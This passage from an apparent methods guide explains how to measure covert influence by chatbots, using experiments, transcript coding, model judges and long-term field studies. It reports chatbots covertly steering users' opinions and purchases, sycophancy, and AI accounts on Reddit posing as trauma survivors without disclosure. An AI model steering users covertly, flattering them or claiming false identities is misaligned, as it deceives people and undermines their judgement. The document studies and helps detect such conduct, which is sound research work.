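The study also had no group that saw a neutral video, so it can't show that the story caused any donations. More people donated after the version with the fairer ending (46% compared with 22%), but the margin of error on that 24-point gap is about 25 points.

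A bodily signal could still help locate the moment in a chat when something happened, but it can't show what the user now believes or whether she noticed the steering.

### A worked example, and the risk of measuring too much

Suppose 500 people talk to the tram chatbot, 500 discuss transport with the unmodified model, and the evaluator measures five outcomes. All figures are invented. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the steering had no effect.

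| Outcome | Unmodified model | Tram chatbot | *p*-value | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the tram, out of 100 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gave their £1 to the tram group | 42% | 54% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Listed quiet streets as a consideration | 20% | 31% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Confidence in their view, out of 100 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 0.043 | 0.07 |
| Support for city borrowing, out of 100 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

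The opinion question shows almost no effect, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 2.3 points. Yet 12 more people in every 100 gave their money to the tram group, and more people thought of quiet streets. Users may have repeated their earlier ratings to stay consistent, while the new questions had no earlier answer to repeat. The chatbot may also have made the tram's benefits come to mind more easily without changing users' overall opinion. Or people may have liked the tram group for some other reason, which the evaluator could check with a second pair of groups.

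Measuring many outcomes makes false alarms likely. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 outcomes it is 64%. The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position $k$ out of $m$ by $m/k$:

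$$q_k = p_k \times \frac{m}{k}$$

If a later result has a lower adjusted *p*-value, the earlier one takes that value. Confidence ranks third of five, so its *p*-value becomes 0.043 × 5/3 ≈ 0.07 and no longer passes.

Whether an effect counts as statistically significant depends on which tests the evaluator corrects together. In the avatar study, the Greta Thunberg avatar's effect on attitudes had a *p*-value of 0.037. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn corrected it alongside eight other outcomes for the same avatar, which gave 0.17. Correcting it alongside the other four conversations' effects on attitudes would have given 0.09. If it had been the study's only planned test, it would have been significant without correction. The finding that only the whale changed attitudes therefore depends partly on how many outcomes the study tested.

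Before collecting data, the evaluator should name one primary outcome, how she will score it, and which other tests she will group when correcting for multiple comparisons. If the worry is that chatbots steer decisions, the paid choice is a sensible primary outcome. If she had named the opinion question instead, she would have to report that her main test found no clear effect and treat the donation result as a strong lead to test in a second experiment. The petition researchers similarly explored the link between opinions and signing in their first experiment, then preregistered the same analysis for their second.

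## Measuring influence from the transcript

All the measures so far require users to answer questions or make choices for a study. An evaluator can also look for influence in what the chatbot and the user wrote. Reading a transcript can't disturb the conversation, and the transcript preserves details that users overlook, such as two flat sentences about buses. But it doesn't record what the user believed before or after the conversation, unless she mentioned it.

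### Writing the categories

The evaluator starts by writing down what counts as an instance of each behaviour and what doesn't. For the tram chatbot, the categories might look like this.

| What to code | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the chatbot's stance | Its replies as a whole make the tram look better | One favourable fact about trams |
| Selective emphasis | Caveats about bus lanes but none about trams | More detail on trams because the user asked for it |
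| Emotional or social pressure | "Families are relying on people like you to back this" | "Some residents find traffic noise stressful" |
| Agreement with the user | Praising her point about cost, then dropping the subject | Confirming a figure that she got right |
| Shifts in the user's wording | She calls buses "unreliable" after the chatbot does | She used the word in her first message |

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used strict exclusions of this kind to code 1,532 comments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. AI accounts had posted the comments without revealing that they were AI. Emotional language did not count as replacing analysis with emotion if it accompanied a sound argument, and a one-sided argument counted as confirmation bias only if it suppressed or dismissed opposing evidence.

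In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession or a personal history. About 93% disagreed with the other person or corrected them, 73% conceded something, and 75% cited outside sources. A reader can tell from the text alone that the identity claims were false, since an AI has no profession or past, but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

Software can help track shifts in wording by converting each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar content get similar lists. Frantzi and colleagues used this method on spoken conversations and found that users moved further from the opening of the conversation than the chatbot did. They also measured how close the chatbot came to everything the user had said. That comparison can't show who was adapting to whom, because the chatbot also looks closer to a user who picks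 up its vocabulary. Comparing later messages with only the user's first one would avoid this problem. Similar wording also doesn't imply agreement, since "trams are worth the money" and "trams aren't worth the money" share nearly all their words.

### Comparing the chatbot with an unsteered model

A reply that lists four caveats about bus lanes may be slanted or fair. To find out, the evaluator gives the same prompt to the unmodified model and compares the replies. Replies to the same prompt vary, so she collects many from each model. The figures below are invented and assume 100 replies to "Should my city build a tram line or add bus lanes?"

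| Feature of the reply | Unmodified model | Tram chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words about the tram | 51% | 66% |
| Caveats about the tram, average | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Caveats about bus lanes, average | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Recommends the tram outright | 4% | 3% |

A coder who looked only for recommendations would find no difference between the two, because the slant is in the length of the descriptions and the missing caveats about trams. The 100 replies to one prompt show only how the chatbot handles that prompt, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with other wordings of the question.

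Later turns are harder to compare because the user's messages respond to what the tram chatbot wrote. The evaluator can give the unmodified model the conversation up to a certain point and have it write the next reply. But the unmodified model may continue a slant already in the conversation, so this method will tend to understate the difference between its replies and the chatbot's.

Users might find such comparisons helpful too. An early version of the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* included examples of how an assistant without the hidden incentive might have replied.

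If the unmodified model is the one being tested, it can't also serve as the neutral standard. The evaluator could instead compare it with other developers' models, although they may share its slant, or with a list of considerations that supporters of both options have agreed on.

### Human coders and model judges

Coding thousands of transcripts by hand takes too long, so researchers usually code a sample and have a language model, known as a judge, code the rest. Frantzi and colleagues had 452 transcripts of conversations with GPT-4o. One researcher coded 57 of them, using 38 to refine the judge's instructions and 19 to test the judge. The team chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because a model from another family was less likely to share GPT-4o's biases. The judge had to quote the passages that supported its codes, which lets a person check the codes.

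Their results show that agreement statistics can mislead when a behaviour is nearly universal. Two codes had the same raw agreement on the 19 test transcripts but very different values of kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Code | Researcher found it in | Judge found it in | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic praise | 18 | 19 | 94.7% | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement and softening) | 18 | 17 | 94.7% | 0.64 |

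The judge found praise in every transcript. It would have agreed with the researcher just as often if it had marked praise as present without reading them, so kappa is zero. For sycophancy, the researcher and the judge agreed on only one transcript that was free of it, and kappa depends heavily on that match. Frantzi and colleagues also report a statistic that fixes chance agreement at 50%. It gives 2 × 0.947 − 1 = 0.89 for both codes, which makes them look equally reliable. With only one transcript free of each behaviour, neither result is strong evidence of whether the judge can recognise when the behaviour is absent. A better test set would include many transcripts with the behaviour and many without it.

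Jaidka and Ahmed used a larger test, with 50 instances for each of eight kinds of biased reasoning. At first, their judge, a Llama model, flagged comments that only described someone else's bias, treated hedged claims as overconfident, and sometimes marked the wrong passage. After they rewrote the judge's instructions, its agreement with the two human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.90 and 0.92.

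The two human annotators agreed with each other less, at 0.84, than the judge agreed with either of them. But they had marked the judge's labels as right or wrong instead of coding from scratch, and people may accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Jaidka and Ahmed also tested the revised judge on the same sample that had guided the revision, and they describe its accuracy as an upper bound. Human coders should record their own codes before they see the judge's, and the final test should use new transcripts.

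### False positives when manipulation is rare

A judge can be accurate on a test set and still give mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, a judge that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 conversations correctly and 495 incorrectly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
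| Not manipulative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations, or 15%, are manipulative. An evaluator who used the share of conversations flagged as the rate of manipulation would report 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

The correction used earlier for awareness questions gives the true rate as (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the evaluator thought that rate was 4% instead of 5%, she would estimate that 2.2% of conversations were manipulative. Testing the judge on 200 clean conversations would leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the false-positive rate, which is far too wide. She would do better to have people read all 585 flagged conversations, plus a random sample of the rest to look for missed cases.

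False alarms distort the result less when the evaluator compares two chatbots. If 20% of the tram chatbot's conversations are manipulative and none of the unmodified model's are, the judge will flag 22% of the tram chatbot's conversations and 5% of the unmodified model's. The 17-point difference comes entirely from manipulation, provided the judge has the same false-alarm rate for both.

Badly written instructions produce more false alarms. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, and recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option. It also warns that when a model writes labels for groups of similar conversations, it can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Such labels can help researchers understand what happens in conversations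 but are unreliable for counting how often it happens.

### Whether detected manipulation predicts belief change

Even a perfect judge of tactics would not necessarily measure influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study by researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, tested this. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others had neither.

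The researchers scored the transcripts using judges with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. They compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved, in either direction.

| What the judge scored | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, with a prompt from research on film dialogue | −0.02 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt from research on courtroom transcripts | 0.04 |
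| Lying, with a prompt from research on simulated conversations | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | −0.02 |
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.14 |

Detected manipulation therefore barely predicted how much a belief changed. With this many people, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.06, so the study can rule out all but a weak relationship. Only the rating of overall persuasiveness was clearly related to the size of the change, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

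The outcome measure may have made the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because it counted the size of a change in either direction, including random movements of the slider and shifts away from the chatbot's aim. But the persuasiveness rating correlated even more weakly (0.095) with changes that took direction into account.

The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were off by 14 points on average. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

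Some of this apparent skill probably comes from the first rating rather than the conversation, because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle. Suppose a judge ignores the conversation and predicts a final rating of 50 for everyone. If first and final ratings vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, its predicted changes will have this correlation with the actual ones:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

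If $\rho$ is 0.7, this is 0.39, about as good as the weakest of the four models. An evaluator should check that a judge does better than a prediction based on the first rating alone before concluding that the judge can infer influence from a transcript.

Finding a tactic in a transcript doesn't show that it changed the user's beliefs. A chatbot can flatter a user who takes no notice, and several crude appeals may have less influence than one well-chosen fact. Detecting tactics can still help to protect people, as the DISARM disclosures did. They covered 17 tactics from the Puppet study's list, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. One person who tried the early version had felt the chatbot pushing but hadn't known how until the labels appeared.

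### Influence without a recognisable tactic

A chatbot can also influence people when nobody has told it to. In the voice study by Frantzi and colleagues, 616 British adults rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. None of the three versions of the chatbot had instructions to persuade. One had no assigned stance, and the other two had instructions to support one side and maintain that stance "if tenable".

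| Chatbot's assigned stance | Opinion change relative to control | Introduced new evidence | Addressed the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74% |
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 85% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 52% |

All three versions changed opinions. The chatbot with no stance moved people towards "not far enough" by about 0.14 SD, as much as ordinary AI summaries of history moved their readers. An evaluator who searched this chatbot's instructions for a hidden aim would have found none. Part of the change may come from participants spending longer on the topic, since the control group only made a short recording.

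The transcripts suggest why one assigned stance was more persuasive than the other. When the chatbot argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 92% of users who agreed with it but only 24% of those who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues think the model argues better for positions close to its own leanings, but acknowledge that there may also be fewer widely accepted arguments for the other side.

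Agreement with the user seemed to affect how the conversation felt more than what people believed afterwards. The judge found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. Users in those conversations rated the chatbot's arguments as 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs on an 11-point scale. They also felt more positive afterwards and rated the chatbot as more persuasive. But sycophancy had no clear association with actual opinion change (−0.05 points). Users found the three versions about equally persuasive, although the versions' effects differed considerably.

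This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't change opinions. By the reported percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the margin of error is about half a point, which is larger than the whole effect of the chatbot with no stance. The threshold for sycophancy was also low. A conversation counted as sycophantic if it had two of five signs. One sign was five or more instances of excessive praise, which a talkative chatbot can easily produce in ten minutes.

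A chatbot that agrees with its users might also push supporters of feminism one way and critics the other. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this and found no clear pattern, but they again had few conversations to compare. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a flattering or a plain-spoken version of the same chatbot would be a much better test.

### What logs of real conversations can show

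In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used model judges to assess about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the University of Toronto, looked for three ways a conversation might undermine a person's judgement. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates of severe cases below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

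| Category | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

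The last column can exceed the one before it because the judge also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the category.

More than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if the whole procedure wrongly rated just 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors alone would outnumber the cases the study found. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,300, researchers would need to test the procedure on about 3,900 harmless conversations without a single error. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their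 rates as precise.

Screening creates the opposite error, because it removed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations before the main judge saw them. The main judge could also miss a slant as slight as the tram chatbot's. "Biased information" counts as moderate under the study's rules, but a judge that reads a single slanted conversation whose facts are accurate has no unslanted version to compare it with.

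Researchers can't tell from the logs how much any belief changed. The most common way Claude might have distorted users' view of reality was by validating what they already thought, so some of these users may have left with the beliefs they came with. Others wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", which is better evidence of a change but could be politeness or enthusiasm. Nobody knows what they would have believed without the conversation. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed any regret, doubt or action that users mentioned in a later conversation or not at all.

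Most people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still expressed those beliefs rather than regret, and they kept rating their conversations favourably. Users who had been influenced without noticing would respond this way, but so would users who had long held the beliefs. Approval ratings therefore can't distinguish a helpful conversation from one that misled a satisfied user.

Logs are more useful for deciding what to test. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software. An evaluator could take common situations from the first group and run randomised experiments on them. Anthropic likewise recommends following up with trials, interviews and analysis of several conversations by the same user.

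### Tests on people who haven't agreed to them

The Reddit comments came from an experiment that tried to measure influence in a natural setting by hiding both the study and the use of AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. They used other models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their posting histories. They told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended.

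The people who replied to the AI had not consented to the experiment, and the forum prohibited undisclosed automation. Users objected especially to the AI's invented identities, which included trauma survivors and members of particular professions. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning.

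A secret test avoids demand effects, but this one had scientific problems as well as ethical ones. Forum members questioned whether the researchers could tell if the accounts replying to the AI were human. The released comments also aren't labeled with the model or instructions that produced them, so Jaidka and Ahmed could describe the tactics used across all the comments but couldn't compare models or instructions.

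Researchers can get consent without revealing the chatbot's aim in advance. Participants in the Puppet study agreed to take part, discussed questions that avoided extreme harms, and learned about the hidden incentive at the end. For research in an online community, Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines might require consulting the community and disclosing AI authorship, and might prohibit invented identities. To test only whether a chatbot's replies are slanted, an evaluator can give the same prompts to the steered and unmodified models, without involving users.

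## Tracking influence over weeks of ordinary use

Most experiments so far measured one conversation that researchers arranged, on a topic they chose. The woman in the tram conversation may use the same chatbot for months, mostly for recipes and work emails, and mention transport twice. Measuring one arranged conversation could overstate the chatbot's influence on her, because in ordinary use the topic may never come up and any effect has time to fade. It could also understate that influence, because small effects may add up and the chatbot has more information about her the longer she uses it.

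People at home may also want information rather than a debate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a side with models that only gave information. Arguing a side had a large effect. The informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. But the chatbot with no assigned stance in Frantzi and colleagues' voice study did shift opinions, so ordinary conversations can sometimes have an effect.

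A chatbot with memory can also give its long-term users different answers from those an evaluator sees. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer. The two rounds without memory showed how much answers vary by chance, and turning memory on added 0.12 SD to that variation. With memory on, answers also leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's own party.

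ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, as in the tram conversation. These figures show that an evaluator who tests only a fresh account will miss part of what regular users read. They don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### An eight-week field experiment

Kalla tested hidden persuasion in everyday use by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the view the person had held at the start. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

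Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

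The sample size gives a rough idea of how precise the smaller figure is. With equal groups of about 1,053 people and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, the standard error would be about 0.026 SD and the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Dropout or a weaker correlation would widen the interval. On these assumptions, the stealth chatbot may have had no effect, or up to about a quarter of the effect of the open conversation. Even a shift of 1 percentage point would amount to 10,000 people in every million users.

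The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 doesn't show how much less persuasive a chatbot becomes when it hides its aim, because the two treatments also differed in exposure and probably in timing. Everyone in the third group was meant to have the persuasive conversation, while people in the first group met the arguments only if they raised the policy. If people answered soon after the open conversation, its effect had little time to fade, whereas some of the stealth arguments were up to eight weeks old. A fourth group that had one arranged conversation with the stealth chatbot would separate the effect of hiding the aim from the effect of rarely getting the chance to argue.

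"Stealth" describes how the chatbot argued, not whether its users noticed. Some may have thought it was fixated on the policy. An evaluator would also need the awareness measures described earlier to call the 0.034 SD shift in attitudes covert influence.

### The effect of assignment and the effect of exposure

Kalla's 0.034 SD is the effect of being assigned the stealth chatbot, averaged over everyone, including people who never mentioned the policy. This is the right estimate for predicting the effect if a company secretly changed its chatbot and people's habits stayed the same. It doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed the views of the people it argued with.

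*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* makes the same distinction with terms from the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and laboratory studies guarantee that they receive it. In the paper's simulations, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. But ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot. A chatbot that people already use every day doesn't have to attract them, although the topic still has to come up.

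If the stealth chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the policy, dividing its average effect on all users by the share who raised it gives the average effect on those who did. If a quarter of users raised it, the effect on them would be 0.034 / 0.25 ≈ 0.14 SD. If everyone did, it would be 0.034 SD. The same overall effect could therefore come from a fairly persuasive chatbot that discussed the policy with few users or from a weak one that discussed it with everyone. The difference matters because a news event could make everybody ask about the policy in the same week, which could make the first chatbot's overall effect much larger.

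An evaluator can measure exposure by logging when users in both groups first mention the topic. In the invented figures below, 1,000 people use a tram chatbot that steers them only when transport comes up, and 1,000 use the unmodified model.

| Users | Tram chatbot | Unmodified model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised transport at least once (250 per group) | 49 | 45 | 4 |
| Never raised it (750 per group) | 44 | 44 | 0 |
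| Everyone | 45.25 | 44.25 | 1 |

The evaluator can safely limit the comparison to users who mentioned transport. Selecting people by what they did after random assignment is usually a mistake, but here the two chatbots behave identically until the user mentions transport, so the steering can't have affected who did. This selection makes the effect four times as large but only doubles the standard error, so the test is more sensitive. The users who never mentioned transport provide a check. If their views differ between the two chatbots by more than chance would explain, the chatbot was probably influencing people in some other way, such as by slanting its answers about house prices.

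The same reasoning doesn't work for the number of mentions. A user who found the tram chatbot's first answer interesting may come back to the subject, so users with five mentions in one group are not comparable to users with five in the other. To measure the effect of repetition, the evaluator could randomize whether the chatbot steers every time transport comes up or only the first time.

People who raise a topic may also differ from those who don't. Someone who asks a chatbot about tram funding probably cares about it more than average, and may know enough to argue back or be unusually open to changing her mind. Arranged conversations also include people who wouldn't have asked, so their average effect could be higher or lower than the effect on people who choose to ask.

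### How quickly effects fade

The first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* measured how much of a conversation's effect remained after five weeks. Its 5,198 American participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making a similar case. A control group watched an unrelated video. The conversations were short, with the typical participant writing about 100 words. Participants then rated three immigration policies on a five-point scale.

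| Compared with the unrelated video | Immediately | Five weeks later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 points | 0.206 points | 57% |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 points | 0.196 points | 56% |

The 0.363 is in points on the five-point scale, unlike Kalla's 0.36, which is in SDs. The chatbot's effect lasted no better than the video's, so there is no sign that conversation makes persuasion more durable. The share remaining is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 40% to 75% if the two estimates are treated as independent.

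Hackenburg and colleagues found a lower figure, with 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month. David Rand, a senior author of experiments in several countries, told AFP that about half the effect was left after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). All these figures come from chatbots that argued a case openly, so the effect of a slant that nobody notices might fade at a different rate.

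Sheen (2025) followed people for longer in a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Americans rated the idea of legal kidney markets from 1 to 9. Most then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for these markets by appealing to the general good, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. The control group wrote a paragraph about their own view, which controls for the effect of just thinking about the subject.

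All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there a week later. At seven weeks only the stories still had a clear effect, although the four kinds combined still showed a change at eighteen weeks. The seven-week result fits Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis, which Sheen cites as evidence that stories can have longer-lasting effects, but it is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. The 449 people left at seven weeks were in five groups of about 90, and a simple comparison of groups that size reliably detects only effects of about 0.42 SD or larger. The other arguments could easily have had smaller effects that the study missed. Comparing the stories directly with the other arguments would be a better test.

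Sheen expected the changes to last because conversation makes people think hard about an issue, which is supposed to produce more durable attitudes. If so, covert influence may fade faster than open persuasion, since someone who doesn't notice a slant has less reason to think about it. In a second experiment, which included free trade as a topic, people with vivid memories of the conversation had changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. A user can therefore keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, so her own account of where it came from is unreliable.

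### Accumulation against decay

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly the earlier ones disappear. Suppose each conversation on a topic moves a user by $d$, the topic comes up $k$ times a week on average, and a share $r$ of any effect survives each week. Just after the last conversation in week $n$, the total effect is

$$E_n = k\,d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = k\,d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

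In the model, every conversation has the same immediate effect, and all effects fade at the same steady rate. If 57% of an effect is left after five weeks, about 89% remains from one week to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues' figure implies a weekly rate of about 80%. The table shows the results if the topic comes up once a week and each conversation moves the user's belief by 0.02 SD, which is too little for almost any single-conversation experiment to detect.

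| Share surviving each week | After 8 weeks | After a year | Five weeks after stopping at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no fading) | 0.16 SD | 1.04 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 89% | 0.11 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 80% | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.03 SD |

With realistic fading, the total effect levels off at $kd/(1-r)$, five to nine times the effect of one weekly conversation, and most of the increase comes in the first few months. Without fading, even a tiny weekly effect would become very large within a year.

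If the model is right, Kalla's eight-week experiment was long enough to see most of the effect. At the two rates of fading, the total effect after eight weeks is 61% or 83% of its eventual level. If the stealth chatbot had continued indefinitely and people had kept raising the policy equally often, the effect would have levelled off at about 0.04 to 0.06 SD.

The model can also be used to calculate the immediate effect of each conversation from the 0.034 SD figure, if users raised the policy at random times during the eight weeks.

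| How often users raised the policy | Immediate effect of each conversation |
|---|---|
| Every week | 0.006 to 0.008 SD |
| Once each | 0.05 to 0.07 SD |
| Once, and only one user in four | 0.20 to 0.26 SD |
| Once, and only one user in ten | 0.49 to 0.65 SD |

The last row is implausible because it would make a stealthy conversation more persuasive than the open one. The row above it is possible, but it would mean that hidden arguments were more than half as persuasive as open ones when users encountered them. All these figures are uncertain because they depend on the estimate of 0.034, and the true value may be zero.

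This simple model may overestimate the total influence, because hearing the same argument a sixth time probably does less than hearing it the first time. But each conversation could also revive the memory of earlier ones and slow the fading. Influence that is covert in a single session may not stay covert for months, because users get more chances to notice it. A user with a 5% chance of noticing it in any one conversation has a 34% chance of noticing it at least once in eight, if the chances are independent.

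### Repeated conversations without an untreated group

In Talk2AI, a study by Carrillo and colleagues, 770 Italians each had four weekly chats with the same model about one set topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each chat, participants reported how strongly they held their original position, how much the conversation had changed their views, how human the model seemed and what they now thought about the topic. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

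People's conviction tended to stay much the same from week to week. The chats may have had no effect, or the first chat may have shifted everyone and the next three done nothing. The ratings would look equally stable in both cases, because the first rating came after the first chat. The study also had no untreated group, so climate news, boredom with the questions and the chats themselves could all contribute to any change between weeks.

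The finding that some people are more easily persuaded is based mainly on self-reported change. People's traits and engagement accounted for 34% of the variation in how much change they reported, and those who trusted AI more reported more change. They may have actually changed more, or they may have been more willing to believe that an AI had influenced them. The hypothetical donation doesn't settle this, since nobody gave up any money.

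The sessions weren't much like ordinary use. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their position, and in the first three rounds the website offered them ready-made replies, including "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Both may have made people more resistant to influence. Of the 2,545 people invited, only 814 completed all four chats, so the results describe people willing to discuss one subject with an AI for a month.

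A similar study could include a comparison group without denying anyone the conversations. The evaluator would ask all participants for their opinion before the first week, then randomly assign some to start immediately and the rest to spend the first four weeks chatting about something else. The waiting group would show how opinions change without the conversations, which its members could have afterwards.

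### Surveys and dropout

Repeated surveys can change the behaviour the study is meant to observe. A user who answers five questions about trams on Monday may ask her chatbot about trams on Tuesday. The evaluator should therefore hide the tram questions among others on schools, parks and local taxes, and leave several weeks between surveys. She could also survey a random subset of each group only at the start and end. If these people raise transport with their chatbots less often than the rest, the extra surveys were prompting those conversations.

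For an eight-week study, a researcher might ask for opinions before the start, in week four and in week eight, then switch everyone to the unmodified AI and ask again in week thirteen. In the model above, an effect of 0.11 SD in week eight drops to 0.06 by week thirteen, so the last survey needs more people than the others. The awareness questions still come after the final opinion survey, and by then many users will have forgotten the conversations. Showing them a passage from their own chats and asking which option it favours may help, although this tests whether they can spot the slant now, not whether they noticed it at the time.

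Participants drop out of long studies. Sheen had 632 participants after exclusions, then 499 after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after eighteen. The immigration experiment kept 3,412 of its 5,198 participants for five weeks. If everyone who left had returned to their original view, the average effect across all participants would have been 0.206 × 0.656 ≈ 0.135 points, and 37% of the initial effect would have remained instead of 57%. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the estimated rate of fading can depend on the participants who dropped out.

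Uneven dropout is worse, because it can create an effect where there is none. Suppose half the users are bus supporters who rate the tram 30, half are tram supporters who rate it 60, and the tram chatbot changes nobody's mind. In the control group, 20% of each side leave, so the average stays at 45. In the steered group, 20% of tram supporters leave but 40% of bus supporters do, because the chatbot's answers annoy them. The average among those who remain is then about 47, a false effect of 2 points. Adjusting for people's first answers fixes this example, but it wouldn't help if people left because of how their opinions had changed. The evaluator should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, and pay them for each survey they complete rather than for each conversation.

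### Topics where eight weeks might matter more

Kalla's experiment covered one economic policy on which people already had a view, and its chatbot always argued against that view. It can't show what a hidden slant does when people know little about the subject, or when the chatbot encourages what they already think, as the personalised election answers did. It also doesn't cover purchases, which benefit the seller even if the chatbot's influence fades within eight weeks. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that concealed its aim raised sponsored choices by about 14 percentage points in a single session.

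Users also ask personal questions far more often than they ask about any one policy. According to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic news report on research at Rutgers University, about 74,000 Americans had 3.9 million conversations with ChatGPT in a year, and 22% of those the researchers could analyse were about health. That averages about eight conversations per person every eight weeks, nearly two of them about health. The sample may not represent American users, but a chatbot with a slant towards one kind of treatment would get more chances to influence users than one with a slant on tariffs.

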